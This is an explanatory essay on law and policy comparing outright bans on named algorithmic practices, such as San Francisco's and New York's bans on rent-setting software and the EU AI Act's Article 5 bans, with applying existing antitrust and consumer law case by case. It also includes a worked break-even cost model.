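# Banning Named Kinds of Algorithm Compared with Applying Existing Law Case by Case

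## Two ways to forbid an automated practice

Governments that want to stop a harmful use of software have two main legal routes. They can pass a law that names the practice and forbids it, as San Francisco did in 2024 with software that advises landlords on rents. Or they can rely on existing laws on competition, consumer protection, data protection, discrimination or human rights, and leave agencies and courts to decide whether the practice breaks them. Governments have faced the same choice with tools that make sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images of real people), prices that sellers set from a customer's personal data, and face recognition.

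A bright-line ban, or simply a ban, is a legal prohibition on a named kind of automated system or use. It applies without anyone weighing the harm in each case. General law is what legislators wrote without a particular technology in mind. The case-by-case route is the application of general law to a system through investigations, lawsuits and official interpretations.

### One landlord, two kinds of law

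A hypothetical landlord with ten apartments in San Francisco subscribes to a program that many of her competitors also use. Every subscriber uploads private records of the rents tenants actually pay, which apartments are empty and when each lease ends. The program pools these records and uses them to recommend a rent for each of her apartments. She usually accepts the recommendation, and she has never discussed rents with another landlord.

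Her city's ban is an ordinance, a law that a city or county passes for its own territory. (A statute is a law that a state or national legislature passes.) Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ban on Automated Rent-Setting* (2024), the case against her would be mostly about the software. She is liable if it performs calculations on competitors' non-public data about rents or occupancy to advise landlords on what to charge or whether to leave an apartment empty, and if she used it when she set her rents. Both conditions are met, so she loses. The program strips the names off the records, but that would not help her because the ordinance also covers anonymized data. Each apartment and each month counts as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1,000. On the plainest reading, a year's use for all ten apartments makes 120 violations and a maximum penalty of $120,000.

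A landlord cannot defend herself against the ban by showing that her rents went down that year. The supervisors settled the question of harm for every landlord when they found that the banned kind of software had contributed to double-digit rent increases and higher vacancy rates. Harm matters a great deal to a ban, but lawmakers assess it when they make the law, not in each landlord's case.

Without the ordinance, a case against the landlord would rest only on antitrust law, the American name for competition law. The oldest federal antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its overview of these laws. A court would therefore have to decide whether the landlord had joined an agreement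 and whether that agreement unreasonably restrained competition.

It is hard to show that the landlord made an agreement with her competitors. Her contract is with the software company, which does not rent out apartments, and she has never spoken to the other landlords. In a joint court brief on rental housing, the FTC and the Justice Department argued that agreeing to use an algorithm is itself an agreement, even if the software maker isn't a competitor, so long as the competitors each sign up knowing that the others are doing the same in concert. They also argued that a landlord is not excused because she sometimes charges less than the program recommends. A judge is free to reject these arguments, but if the judge accepts them, the case depends on what the landlord knew, and the lawyers will want her emails and the vendor's sales brochures.

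In competition law, courts condemn some agreements, such as plain price fixing, under a per se rule, without examining their effects in the case at hand or allowing any justification. They judge all other agreements under the "rule of reason", looking at all the circumstances. In our landlord's case, those could include how much of the local market the subscribers control, whether rents rose, and whether the program did any good, such as filling empty apartments faster. The law professor Yoo (2024), in *Conceptual Frameworks to Guide When to Replace Competition Law with Rules*, points out that the Supreme Court permits a per se rule only after courts have had considerable experience with the type of restraint. Courts have little experience with a new kind of software, unless they decide that it is a form of price fixing they already know.

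When existing law is applied case by case, small facts can matter that would not matter under a ban. According to JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting*, courts have generally thought that collecting old data harms competition less than collecting current data, whereas New York State's ban on rent-setting software treats both alike. A landlord whose program used only last year's rents could therefore point to the age of the data in an antitrust case, but that argument would not help under New York's ban.

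### Rules, standards and bad fits

Legal theorists describe this contrast as one between rules and standards. A rule settles in advance what the law forbids; a standard leaves that for someone to judge afterwards. Yoo's example is the road: a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. The economist and lawyer Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, puts the difference down to timing, that is, whether a law gets its content before people act or after. Kaplow keeps this apart from the question of how complicated the law is. A rule can run to forty pages of definitions and still be a rule. (His main concern is what each form costs to write, to obey and to apply.)

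The choice also affects how much power the person applying the law has. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a police officer who, if ordered to ticket everyone driving above 55, decides only how fast a car was going, but if ordered to "ensure safe driving", decides what safe driving is. A judge who hears the landlord's case under the ordinance is in roughly the position of the officer with the speed limit, but would have far more to decide under the Sherman Act.

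A law can be over-inclusive, forbidding harmless conduct, and under-inclusive, missing harmful conduct of the same kind. Schauer illustrates both with a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign, which keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but not a customer's bear or pig. A minimum driving age of sixteen has both faults, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't.

A ban can also be over-inclusive. Suppose the program recommends lower rents, and our landlord cuts hers and fills her apartments. She has still broken the ordinance. Terziev and Gulker (2026), writing for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, make a version of this objection in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*. They argue that whether an algorithm helps or harms consumers depends on the data it uses and the goals of the software. That is surely right, but whether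 it counts heavily against a ban depends on how common the helpful uses are, and on whether landlords could get the same help from software that does not use competitors' private data.

The ordinance is under-inclusive. If a landlord cancels her software subscription and phones three rivals every Monday to agree on rents, the ordinance does not apply because no algorithm is involved, yet this is conventional price fixing and the Sherman Act plainly covers it. Other gaps are deliberate. The supervisors wrote that they did not mean to prevent software that works from public data, even though such software might also push rents up.

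Officials tend to find it easier to narrow a rule than to extend it. Schauer observes that letting a guide dog past a "no dogs" sign seems a smaller assertion of authority than extending the sign to bears, though he warns that this impression rests on a particular view of which official errors are worse. If judges share this tendency, a gap in a ban will usually remain until lawmakers amend the text, unless general law covers it. So it matters whether a ban and general law can apply together. New York's statute preserves all other state law. The position elsewhere is less certain. Yoo reports that European courts let regulation and competition law apply to the same conduct, while the US Supreme Court has at times treated the existence of regulation as a reason not to apply antitrust law.

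### Most laws sit somewhere in between

Schauer describes rule-bound and case-by-case decisions as points on a continuum, and actual bans fit that description. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), for example, software performs a forbidden "coordinating function" if it collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more separate owners or managers, processes that information by computation, and recommends rents or other lease terms. Applying this definition takes little judgment. The statute also settles the hardest issue in the antitrust case by treating a landlord who sets rents on such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement. But she breaks the law only if she acts "knowingly or with reckless disregard", wording that San Francisco's ordinance does not contain. Somebody has to judge whether she did, and a landlord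 who honestly did not know where the program's numbers came from has an argument in New York.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative systems that "materially distort" a person's behavior by "appreciably impairing" the ability to make an informed decision, but only where the result is harm or likely harm. A regulator deciding how much impairment is appreciable is doing much the same work as a judge applying a standard, even though Loring and Lee (2025), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Algorithmic Authority*, call the Article 5 bans "solid walls".

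Courts and agencies can also turn general law into something like a specific rule. The text of the Sherman Act does not contain the per se rule against price fixing. Courts created it through precedent, the practice by which a court's decision guides or binds courts in later cases. Once a high enough court has held that pooled rent software amounts to price fixing, the next landlord's trial will be much shorter. Agencies can issue a declaratory ruling, a formal statement that an existing law already covers a given practice. Less formal guidance can have a similar effect. Loring and Lee cite circulars in which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied an older credit law to automated lending. Under these circulars, a lender who turns someone down must give specific reasons and cannot simply cite "the algorithm".

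### Who has to act

Lawmakers must first pass a ban, and someone must then bring cases to enforce it. San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, passed the ordinance by eleven votes to none on September 3, 2024. The City Attorney, a public official, can sue both the companies that sell the software and the landlords who use it. A tenant can sue a landlord, but not the seller, through a private right of action, which allows an affected person, and not only a public authority, to sue under a law. The City and County of San Francisco's *Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited* now extends that right to nonprofit groups whose main mission is protecting the city's tenants, under an amendment that took effect in October 2025. A court still decides each case, but it has less to decide than it would under existing law.

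The case-by-case route needs no new vote, so it can begin as soon as someone with the power to sue is willing to. The FTC can bring a case against our landlord under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The Justice Department can sue under the Sherman Act. It can also prosecute if the violation is clear and intentional, and an individual then faces up to ten years in prison. State attorneys general can enforce state antitrust laws, most of which also let private parties sue. People harmed by the conduct can sue under federal law for three times their losses. These sanctions are much heavier than $1,000 per apartment per month, but the claimant has to prove much more to obtain them.

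### Four dates for comparing speed

The supervisors gave speed as one reason for a ban, writing that court processes "may take years to resolve" and that they wanted immediate relief for tenants. At first look, events proved them right. The ordinance took effect on October 14, 2024, less than six weeks after the final vote. In late 2022, renters had begun filing antitrust suits against dozens of big landlords and RealPage, the largest company in the market. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that it took until October 2026 for a filing to record the court's approval of the settlements.

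But this compares the day a ban began to apply with the day a lawsuit paid out. A fair comparison needs the same events on both sides, and four dates will do:

- when the practice became publicly known;
- when a law or ruling first bound those doing it;
- when someone could enforce that law or ruling;
- when the first penalty or remedy followed.

In San Francisco the second and third dates fell together, but a legislature can make a ban binding in January and give the regulator power to fine only from August. A court can also block enforcement. New York's governor signed that state's ban on October 16, 2025, and the text set it to take effect sixty days later, according to *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins. RealPage then won a preliminary injunction, which stops the state's attorney general from enforcing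 part of the statute until the judge can decide the whole case. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found the company "marginally" likely to succeed in its claim that the statute regulates speech protected by the First Amendment. New York has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

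The second date is hard to pin down for a general law. The first ruling or order that applied the old law to the new practice and bound someone gives a more informative date than the law's enactment. In one sense the Sherman Act has bound every American landlord since 1890, more than a century before any ban on software, but that date is of little use to a tenant because nobody could be sure that the act covered pooled rent data.

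### What else the routes have to answer for

Speed matters little if a law covers the wrong people. Coverage means which landlords and sellers a law reaches, including any harmless ones. Proof means what a claimant must establish and whose records they need to do it. A description of the software may be enough under San Francisco's ordinance, while an antitrust case may need the landlord's correspondence and an economist's study of the local market. Enforcement depends on whether anyone has the money, staff and motive to bring a case, and a tenant who overpaid by $40 a month is unlikely to hire an economist.

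Adaptability is harder to judge in advance, because it depends on what the software vendor does next. The vendor might stop feeding competitors' current records into each recommendation, and instead train a model on them once and then delete them. New York's definition expressly includes using the information to train an algorithm. San Francisco's text mentions only performing calculations on non-public competitor data. Until the supervisors amended it, our landlord's lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover the redesign. Under the Sherman Act, the judge would still have to decide the same two issues, the agreement and its effect on competition, probably with new expert witnesses.

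## When a ban costs less than judging cases one by one

Each antitrust case about rent software needs its own lawyers, expert witnesses and judge. A legislature that bans the software does much of that work once for all cases. Whether the ban is cheaper depends on how often the conduct occurs, a central point of Kaplow's article on rules and standards.

Lawmakers spend more on a rule than on a standard, because they have to find out in advance which conduct is harmful and then describe it. If they write a standard, other people do that work later. Anyone who wants to obey it has to predict what a judge would decide, or pay a lawyer to do so, and the judge has to work out the answer if a dispute reaches court. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives an example from water pollution. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard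 might only forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave a court to decide afterwards whether a chemical was hazardous. It makes sense for the government to test a chemical once and put the result in a rule if a thousand factories use it, but testing it in advance is probably a waste of money if one factory uses it once in ten years.

People also tend to follow a rule more closely than a standard, since they can find out more easily what it requires. A factory manager can check a list of hazardous substances in five minutes, but she is unlikely to commission a toxicology study to learn what "hazardous" means. Under a standard, she might therefore release something dangerous, or pay to avoid releasing something harmless. A rule loses some of this advantage if it is too long or technical for most people to read, but Kaplow doesn't think widespread ignorance of a detailed law proves it too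 detailed. Most drivers can ignore the rules on routes for hazardous cargo, as long as the few who regularly carry it learn them. Similarly, a ban on rent software could work even if most landlords never read its definitions, provided the software companies do.

### Why every rule misfires somewhere

Eighteen years before Kaplow's article, Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, placed rules and standards on a single scale from precise to vague. In their account, a law can be too precise or too vague. Precise laws cost more to write and less to enforce, but they fit the lawmakers' purpose badly in some cases and go out of date sooner.

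A more detailed rule can match penalties more closely to harm. For example, a law that sets a separate penalty for each pollutant, based on its harm, deters the worst releases more strongly, and the mild ones less, than a law with one average penalty. Kaplow concludes that detail is most valuable where harm varies a lot from act to act and people can easily find out which category their own act falls into.

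Even so, lawmakers cannot word a rule so that it is clear, easy to apply and accurate all at once. Diver illustrates this in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) with an American aviation rule that barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting a commercial airliner. The rule is easy to understand and apply, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and may leave some unfit pilots of 55 in the cockpit. Regulators could instead bar any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which sounds closer to what they want, but people would disagree about what it means. Or they could publish tables combining factors such as age, blood pressure, eyesight and flying hours, which might sort pilots accurately but would be hard to use. Exceptions to the age limit have the same problems. An exception for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, and one for pilots who can lift 150 pounds and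 run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but tests the wrong thing.

Schauer explains why better drafting cannot remove this problem altogether. A rule has to pick out some observable feature, such as a birthday or the use of competitors' private data, that usually but not always accompanies the harm. Lawmakers could let officials set the rule aside whenever it fails to serve its purpose, but officials would then be judging every case by that purpose, and the rule would no longer affect their decisions.

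A ban's mistakes should be compared with the decisions of real judges, not perfect ones. Kaplow objects to commentators' frequent assumption that a standard lets the court consider everything relevant, because that would require almost unlimited time and money. In an ordinary dispute over a modest sum, nobody commissions a large number of expert studies. Judges applying a standard will also condemn some harmless conduct and excuse some harmful conduct, so only the additional losses a ban causes should count against it.

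### A break-even calculation

A simple inequality puts these costs together. A ban is cheaper than the case-by-case route when

*F* < *N* × (*s* − *e*)

Here *F* is the extra cost of making the ban, *N* is the number of acts it governs, *s* is the amount saved per act on legal advice and adjudication, and *e* is the extra loss per act from wrong outcomes.

In this example, which uses invented figures, an act is one landlord's decision to use a rent-setting program for a year. Making the ban, including hearings, studies and drafting, costs $9 million more than leaving the matter to antitrust law. Under the ban, landlords spend $500 less on legal advice per act, and one act in a hundred leads to a lawsuit that costs $100,000 less than an antitrust suit, so the average saving is $1,500 per act. But one act in ten is a helpful use of the software that a court would have allowed and the ban forbids.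 Each of these lost uses costs society $9,000, or $900 averaged over all acts. The net saving is therefore $600 per act, so the ban breaks even at 15,000 acts and is cheaper above that number.

The result depends heavily on how well the ban fits. If the extra loss from mistakes is $1,200 per act instead of $900, the net saving halves and the break-even point doubles to 30,000 acts. At $1,500 the ban never pays for itself, however common the software is, because the extra mistakes cost as much per act as the ban saves in legal fees.

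Lawmakers may also have to pay to amend the ban. If a software company redesigns its product to fall outside the ban's definition, and an amendment to cover the new design costs $3 million, the break-even point rises from 15,000 acts to 20,000.

Courts can reduce the ban's advantage too. Suppose that after 5,000 acts a high court rules that pooled rent software is price fixing. Antitrust law might then be about as cheap to apply as the ban, and might forbid much the same conduct. The ban's advantage of $600 per act would apply only to the first 5,000 acts, for a total of $3 million. That is well short of the ban's extra cost, even if landlords go on to commit another 100,000 acts.

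All of this leaves out delay, which calls for an addition to Kaplow's reasoning. At 10,000 acts, the ban in the example saves $6 million and costs $9 million, so it falls $3 million short. But suppose that the software does $0.5 million of harm every month until some law stops it. The ban then comes out ahead if it binds landlords more than six months earlier than a court ruling would. With *h* for the harm per month and *m* for the number of months by which the ban comes first, the inequality becomes

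*F* < *N* × (*s* − *e*) + *h* × *m*

If the court would have ruled before the ban took effect, *m* is negative and the delay counts against the ban. *h* includes only the harm the ban would prevent, so a ban that landlords ignore, or that a judge has stopped the state from enforcing, may do little good in the months before a ruling.

Nobody has good values for most of these quantities, so the calculation is more useful for finding out what people disagree about, which is mostly *e* and *h*.

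### How court cases turn into bans

A government can start by judging cases one by one and adopt a ban later. Judges develop antitrust's per se rules this way. Once they have repeatedly reached the same result about a type of agreement, examining another is unlikely to teach them much, so they condemn the whole type. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to let oil companies defend a scheme to prop up gasoline prices by arguing that it had ended ruinous competition. In *United States v. Topco* (1972), it applied a per se rule to supermarket chains that had divided sales territories among themselves.

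A rule made this way costs little to write because the parties to the earlier cases have already paid for most of the research. It should also fit the problem better than a guess made at the start. But the research takes years, and people harmed in the meantime have to live with the effects.

*Costs and Benefits of per Se Rules in Antitrust Enforcement* (1994) describes the usual justification for per se rules, which ban conduct outright, as an explicit comparison of costs and benefits. It cites a leading treatise according to which such rules "greatly simplify and speed up" prosecution. In *Per Se in Itself*, the law professor Woodcock adds a benefit that the break-even calculation leaves out: because enforcement agencies have limited budgets, a ban on one kind of conduct frees staff to review others. For example, an agency with twenty investigators and four kinds of conduct to review could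 assign five to each. If it could enforce a ban on one kind with a single investigator, it would have nineteen for the other three, more than six each, and would probably make fewer mistakes there. Woodcock argues that for reasons like this a ban can reduce the total cost of errors even when it condemns some good conduct, and even when the agency could afford to review everything carefully.

Since the 1970s, the Supreme Court has turned many per se rules back into case-by-case tests. In 2007, for instance, it dropped a 1911 rule that barred manufacturers from setting minimum retail prices. Manne (2021), responding to Woodcock, quotes his complaint that these changes have raised the cost of enforcement. Manne founded the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that generally favors case-by-case antitrust enforcement over new prohibitions.

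The usual argument for judging cases one by one compares two kinds of mistake. If a court wrongly allows a harmful practice, the high prices may attract competitors, who limit the damage. If a rule wrongly forbids a useful practice, nobody can try it, so nobody learns that it was useful. This is a good reason to be cautious about banning business methods that are new and poorly understood. It is less convincing for pooled rent software, where the complaint is that competitors use the program too. New buildings might still bring rents down eventually, but they take years to build.

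According to *The Chicago School and the Formal Rule of Law*, Robert Bork, Richard Posner, Frank Easterbrook and other Chicago School scholars supported overturning per se bans but consistently rejected open-ended review of effects as the replacement. These scholars, who brought economic analysis into antitrust, wanted to build the economics into rules, presumptions and structured tests beforehand. A presumption can give a legislature much of what it wants from a ban. For example, the legislature could presume that rent-setting software that pools data harms competition, but let a landlord prove otherwise. This would save the claimant the cost of an economist in most cases while still allowing helpful uses. The landlord would then have to pay for the economist, and a small landlord probably couldn't.

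Court-made bans can also become outdated. In *The Future Adaptation of the Per Se Rule*, Kovacic (2021) suggests periodic proceedings to reassess how the law classifies conduct, along with a research agenda, litigation, rulemaking and policy guidance. Legislatures could similarly set a date for reviewing a ban.

### The argument over bans on AI

The AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* lists eleven uses of AI that the institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, wants lawmakers to prohibit. They include emotion detection, predictive policing, setting prices or wages from surveillance data, denying health insurance claims, sexually explicit deepfakes and all military applications. The institute argues that bans make it clear that the public decides whether and how AI systems are used. This is a claim about who should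 have power, so a calculation of legal costs can't refute it. Someone who thinks a company should not read its workers' emotions at all will still object even if some of the readings do no harm.

The calculation suggests that the eleven bans would perform very differently. Sellers set enormous numbers of prices, so a ban on using surveillance data to set them would spread its cost over many acts. A single ban on "military applications" would have a large *e* because it would cover both a program that schedules truck repairs and one that selects targets. A ban on using AI for the sexual exploitation of minors would forbid almost nothing harmless, but criminal law already prohibits the exploitation itself, so the ban might do little to reduce legal uncertainty.

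Hartzog, Richards and colleagues make a fuller argument in *Against AI Half Measures* (2025). They accept that the "half measures" of transparency, bias correction, voluntary ethics codes and individual control over data are worth having, but they think lawmakers who go straight to safeguards skip the earlier question of whether a particular system should exist at all. Their main example is face recognition. Lawmakers and companies discussed consent, ethics and bias while other companies were collecting huge numbers of faces from the web. Even a law that restricts the technology can help make it normal, and they believe Maryland's 2024 law on police use of face recognition has that side effect.

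Much of this supports strong law in general more than it supports bans. A court that ruled the collection of faces illegal under an old privacy law and ordered the company to delete them would not be taking a half measure either. Hartzog and colleagues largely accept this. They reserve bans for the most dangerous designs and uses, and also propose broad duties of loyalty and care, which courts would have to interpret case by case. They concede that rules about a specific technology may become outdated, while general standards have adapted well, and cite the FTC's work against unfair and deceptive practices.

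The law professor Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the general law on fraud, contracts and injuries can handle most new harms, and that legal changes in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". He describes a cycle, from the printing press through comic books and video games to AI, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate against it.

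Dickinson's case rests partly on the argument that legislators cannot know how a technology will develop and lack the detailed local knowledge they need to write good rules about it. This is a serious objection to a law that tries to anticipate the dangers of systems nobody has built, but a weaker one to a ban on something landlords are already doing to tenants. Legislators still have to guess how software companies will redesign their products, but they can amend the ban if they guess wrong. Dickinson doubts that they will make such corrections, because American agencies now face so many procedural hurdles that they avoid changing their rules. That is a bigger problem for a federal agency than for a city. San Francisco amended its rent-software ordinance about a year after it took effect, although the amendment widened the right to sue and did not update the definition of the software.

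Dickinson also warns of capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A few large companies have a lot to gain from favorable wording and will lobby hard for it, while the millions of people who stand to lose a little each won't. He points to a 2024 Mississippi law that makes social media companies verify their users' ages. Two small competitors to the big platforms struggled with it: Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. But that law imposes a duty only large companies can afford, whereas a landlord with ten apartments can comply with a flat ban by canceling a subscription. The greater danger with bans is that lobbyists could weaken them by changing a few words in the exemptions or definitions. Wealthy companies also have an advantage in court, because they can settle the cases they expect to lose,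 before a judge sets a precedent, and fight the others to the end.

Officials might also enforce a new law selectively, against companies or people they dislike. Dickinson values general law partly because it applies to everyone, "politically favored or not". Yet a vague general law can give an official more freedom to pick a target than a precise ban does, as Schauer's police officer example suggests. Diver similarly writes that clear rules help to separate the outcome of a decision from the person who makes it. Dickinson uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, as a case study of what goes wrong when officials have the power to pick targets. That law forbids access to a computer "without authorization", a phrase that courts argued over for decades, so the example counts against vague wording at least as much as against laws about technology. Even when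 a ban is clearly worded, officials still choose whom to charge, for example if thousands of landlords break it and the city sues only four.

The best reply to Dickinson from supporters of bans is that harm continues while courts deliberate. While a court considers whether pooled rent software is legal, companies keep selling it and tenants keep paying the resulting rents. The legal scholar Howard Latin, writing about how judges should handle scientific uncertainty, observes that a court, unlike a scientist, cannot stay neutral by waiting for better data, because "no decision" favors whoever benefits from the existing situation. He infers that legal decision-makers must often use crude rules that they can apply, even if those rules exclude some relevant facts.

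Defenders of general law can answer that it applies during the wait, even before anyone has confirmed how. A landlord who may one day owe tenants three times their losses already has a reason to be careful, and the tenants may eventually get their money back. This answer is weaker when money cannot repair the harm. Renters in the RealPage litigation are due to get some money back, though years late and probably less than some of them lost. A teenager whose classmates have passed around a fake nude picture of her can win damages too, but the court cannot make them forget it or ensure that every copy is deleted. Nearly all of the harm done to her during the delay therefore belongs in *h*, while the part of the renters' losses that is repaid can be subtracted.

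## How a ban is written, interpreted and amended

A ban's wording mostly determines how many harmless acts it catches and how many harmful ones it misses. A ban on software can have six parts: the system or technique it covers, the data the software uses, the people who must obey, the act they must not commit, the purpose or effect the act must have to be banned, and exceptions. Many bans leave out one or two of these.

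San Francisco's rent ordinance shows how each part of a ban's wording affects its reach. The ordinance specifies the software, the data (competitors' non-public information), the sellers and landlords it applies to, and the prohibited conduct, but a violation does not require a harmful effect. If the supervisors had left out "non-public", the ban would also cover a program that only reads advertised rents on public websites. If they had added "in a way that raises rents", a tenant would have to prove the increase, making her lawsuit more like an antitrust case.

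### The list in Article 5

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a list of bans. The original list, which began to apply on February 2, 2025, had eight, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) deal with each of them at length. (The Commission is the EU's executive body.) In brief, the eight bans cover:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
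- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm;
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face recognition databases by collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
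- inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
- sorting individuals by their biometric data (measurements of the body or of physical behavior) to infer their race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- identifying people at a distance in real time in public places for law enforcement, for example by live face recognition, except for a few purposes such as finding abduction victims.

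A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act added bans on tools that make sexual deepfakes and tools that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Seven of the original eight bans apply both to providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it, and to deployers, who use it professionally. The eighth, on live identification, forbids only use. A company can therefore sell a live identification system without breaking Article 5, for example to a police force that wants it for one of the permitted searches.

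Purpose matters a great deal in that ban too. By the European Commission's reading, a shopping mall may scan its visitors' faces for shoplifters on its own account, as far as Article 5 is concerned, but not if the police have entrusted it with the job. The cameras, the software and the faces could be identical. (Data protection law may still stand in the mall's way.)

Some exceptions are easy to miss because they appear in another part of the act. Article 2 exempts military and national security uses, research on systems that have not reached the market, and purely personal use, such as a homeowner's face recognition lock.

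### Emotion recognition, which is close to a rule

Two of the original bans show how differently lawmakers can fill in the six parts.

| Part | Emotion recognition | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| System or technique | AI that infers emotions | AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Data | Biometric data, as the Commission reads it | Any |
| People | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers |
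| Act | Marketing, supplying for this purpose, or using | Marketing, supplying or using |
| Purpose or effect | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Distorted behavior, and actual or likely significant harm |
| Exceptions | Medical or safety reasons | None in the ban itself |

A call center that uses software to detect anger in its employees' voices breaks the emotion recognition ban. It cannot defend itself by showing that the software was accurate or that nobody lost a bonus. As in San Francisco, lawmakers decided the question of harm in advance. They wrote in the act's preamble that the science is weak, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Another reason was that workers and students have much less power than the institutions watching them. The call center may use the same software on its customers, because the ban covers only work and education.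 That use counts as "high-risk", which the act allows under conditions.

Several words in the ban on workplace emotion recognition need interpreting. The European Commission reads "workplace" broadly, to include volunteers, job applicants, and home offices reached by video call. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, describes the ban as covering the whole employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may not monitor staff for boredom or burnout, but may check the stress or concentration of someone operating dangerous machinery, as long as it does not also use the results to judge that person's work.

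The Commission's reading of which data the ban covers limits it more. The ban mentions no particular kind of data, but the act elsewhere defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, and the Commission applies that limit to the ban for consistency. This ban therefore prohibits an employer from inferring that a worker is angry from the way she hits the keys, but not from the words she types.

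Even the meaning of "biometric data" is open to dispute, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a commentary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, such data is biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition has no such condition, and the Commission uses that wider definition for the ban. But under the act's preamble, the term should be read in the light of the GDPR. If a court chose the GDPR's definition, many emotion recognition systems would escape the ban, because they can infer emotions from a face without being able to identify the person.

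The Future of Privacy Forum lists other doubts about what the ban covers. One is whether it covers software that infers intentions, for example by concluding from an employee's face on video calls that she is about to resign. The act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but the ban and the part of the preamble that explains it do not mention them. The Dutch data protection authority and the Commission both think the ban covers them. The act also does not separate emotions from moods, or settle whether the ban applies to a meeting transcription tool that infers emotions as a side feature.

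These uncertainties are real, but most are about what words mean. Once the EU's highest court has decided whether intentions count, no other employer has to argue the point. That preserves much of the saving that Kaplow attributes to rules.

The hardest of the Commission's examples would let a call center use emotion recognition to train its employees, as long as the personnel department does not see the results and they cannot affect anyone's assessment, promotion or working relationship. Training is neither a medical nor a safety reason, so it is hard to find this exception in the text. The exception does fit the ban's purpose, because a tool is less of a threat when the employer cannot use its results against anyone. But the Commission is doing what Schauer described, setting a rule aside where its purpose does not seem to apply. The condition is also difficult to check, since a team leader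 who sits in on the training may well remember who sounded furious when assessing them later.

### Manipulation, which works like a standard

The manipulation ban has four conditions, and the European Commission insists that all of them must be present, with a plausible causal link between the last three:

1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
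3. The technique materially distorts people's behavior, or aims to. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The resulting behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the ban grew during drafting. The Commission's original proposal covered subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones. The final text also covers systems that distort behavior even when nobody intended them to. These changes closed gaps but made the ban harder to apply. An engineer can measure how long an image stays on the screen, while calling a message manipulative requires somebody to decide what fair persuasion would have looked like.

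The third and fourth conditions are matters of degree. The European Commission judges whether a system distorts behavior by considering how it would affect an average member of the group it targets, a test borrowed from consumer law. If the system tailors its messages to each person, a regulator may have to look at particular individuals instead. A regulator deciding whether harm is significant should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Serious injuries would count as significant harm, but bruises usually would not.

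The ban can apply to a chatbot that learns to manipulate people from its training data, even if its provider never wanted that. But the Commission would not treat the technique as purposeful if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent harm. A regulator then has to decide which steps were appropriate, which is much like deciding whether a driver took reasonable care.

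The Commission discusses a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, which it treats as a borderline case. The ban names such techniques, and users may suffer discomfort and stress. The Commission nevertheless thinks the chatbot is lawful, because the discomfort is temporary and the long-term health benefits outweigh it. A bright-line ban is meant to make this weighing of harms and benefits unnecessary. In another of the Commission's examples, a wellness chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water, risking heart attacks, would break the ban even if its provider meant well. Many products will fall between these two, and a description of the software will not show whether they are banned.

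Lawmakers could have written a simpler ban on every use of subliminal techniques, like the one EU broadcasting law already applies to audiovisual advertising. For AI systems, such a ban would outlaw the smoking chatbot but miss a companion app that makes lonely people dependent on it without subliminal techniques. Diver illustrated the same difficulty with the retirement age for pilots. The EU chose a ban that fits its purpose better but is harder to apply.

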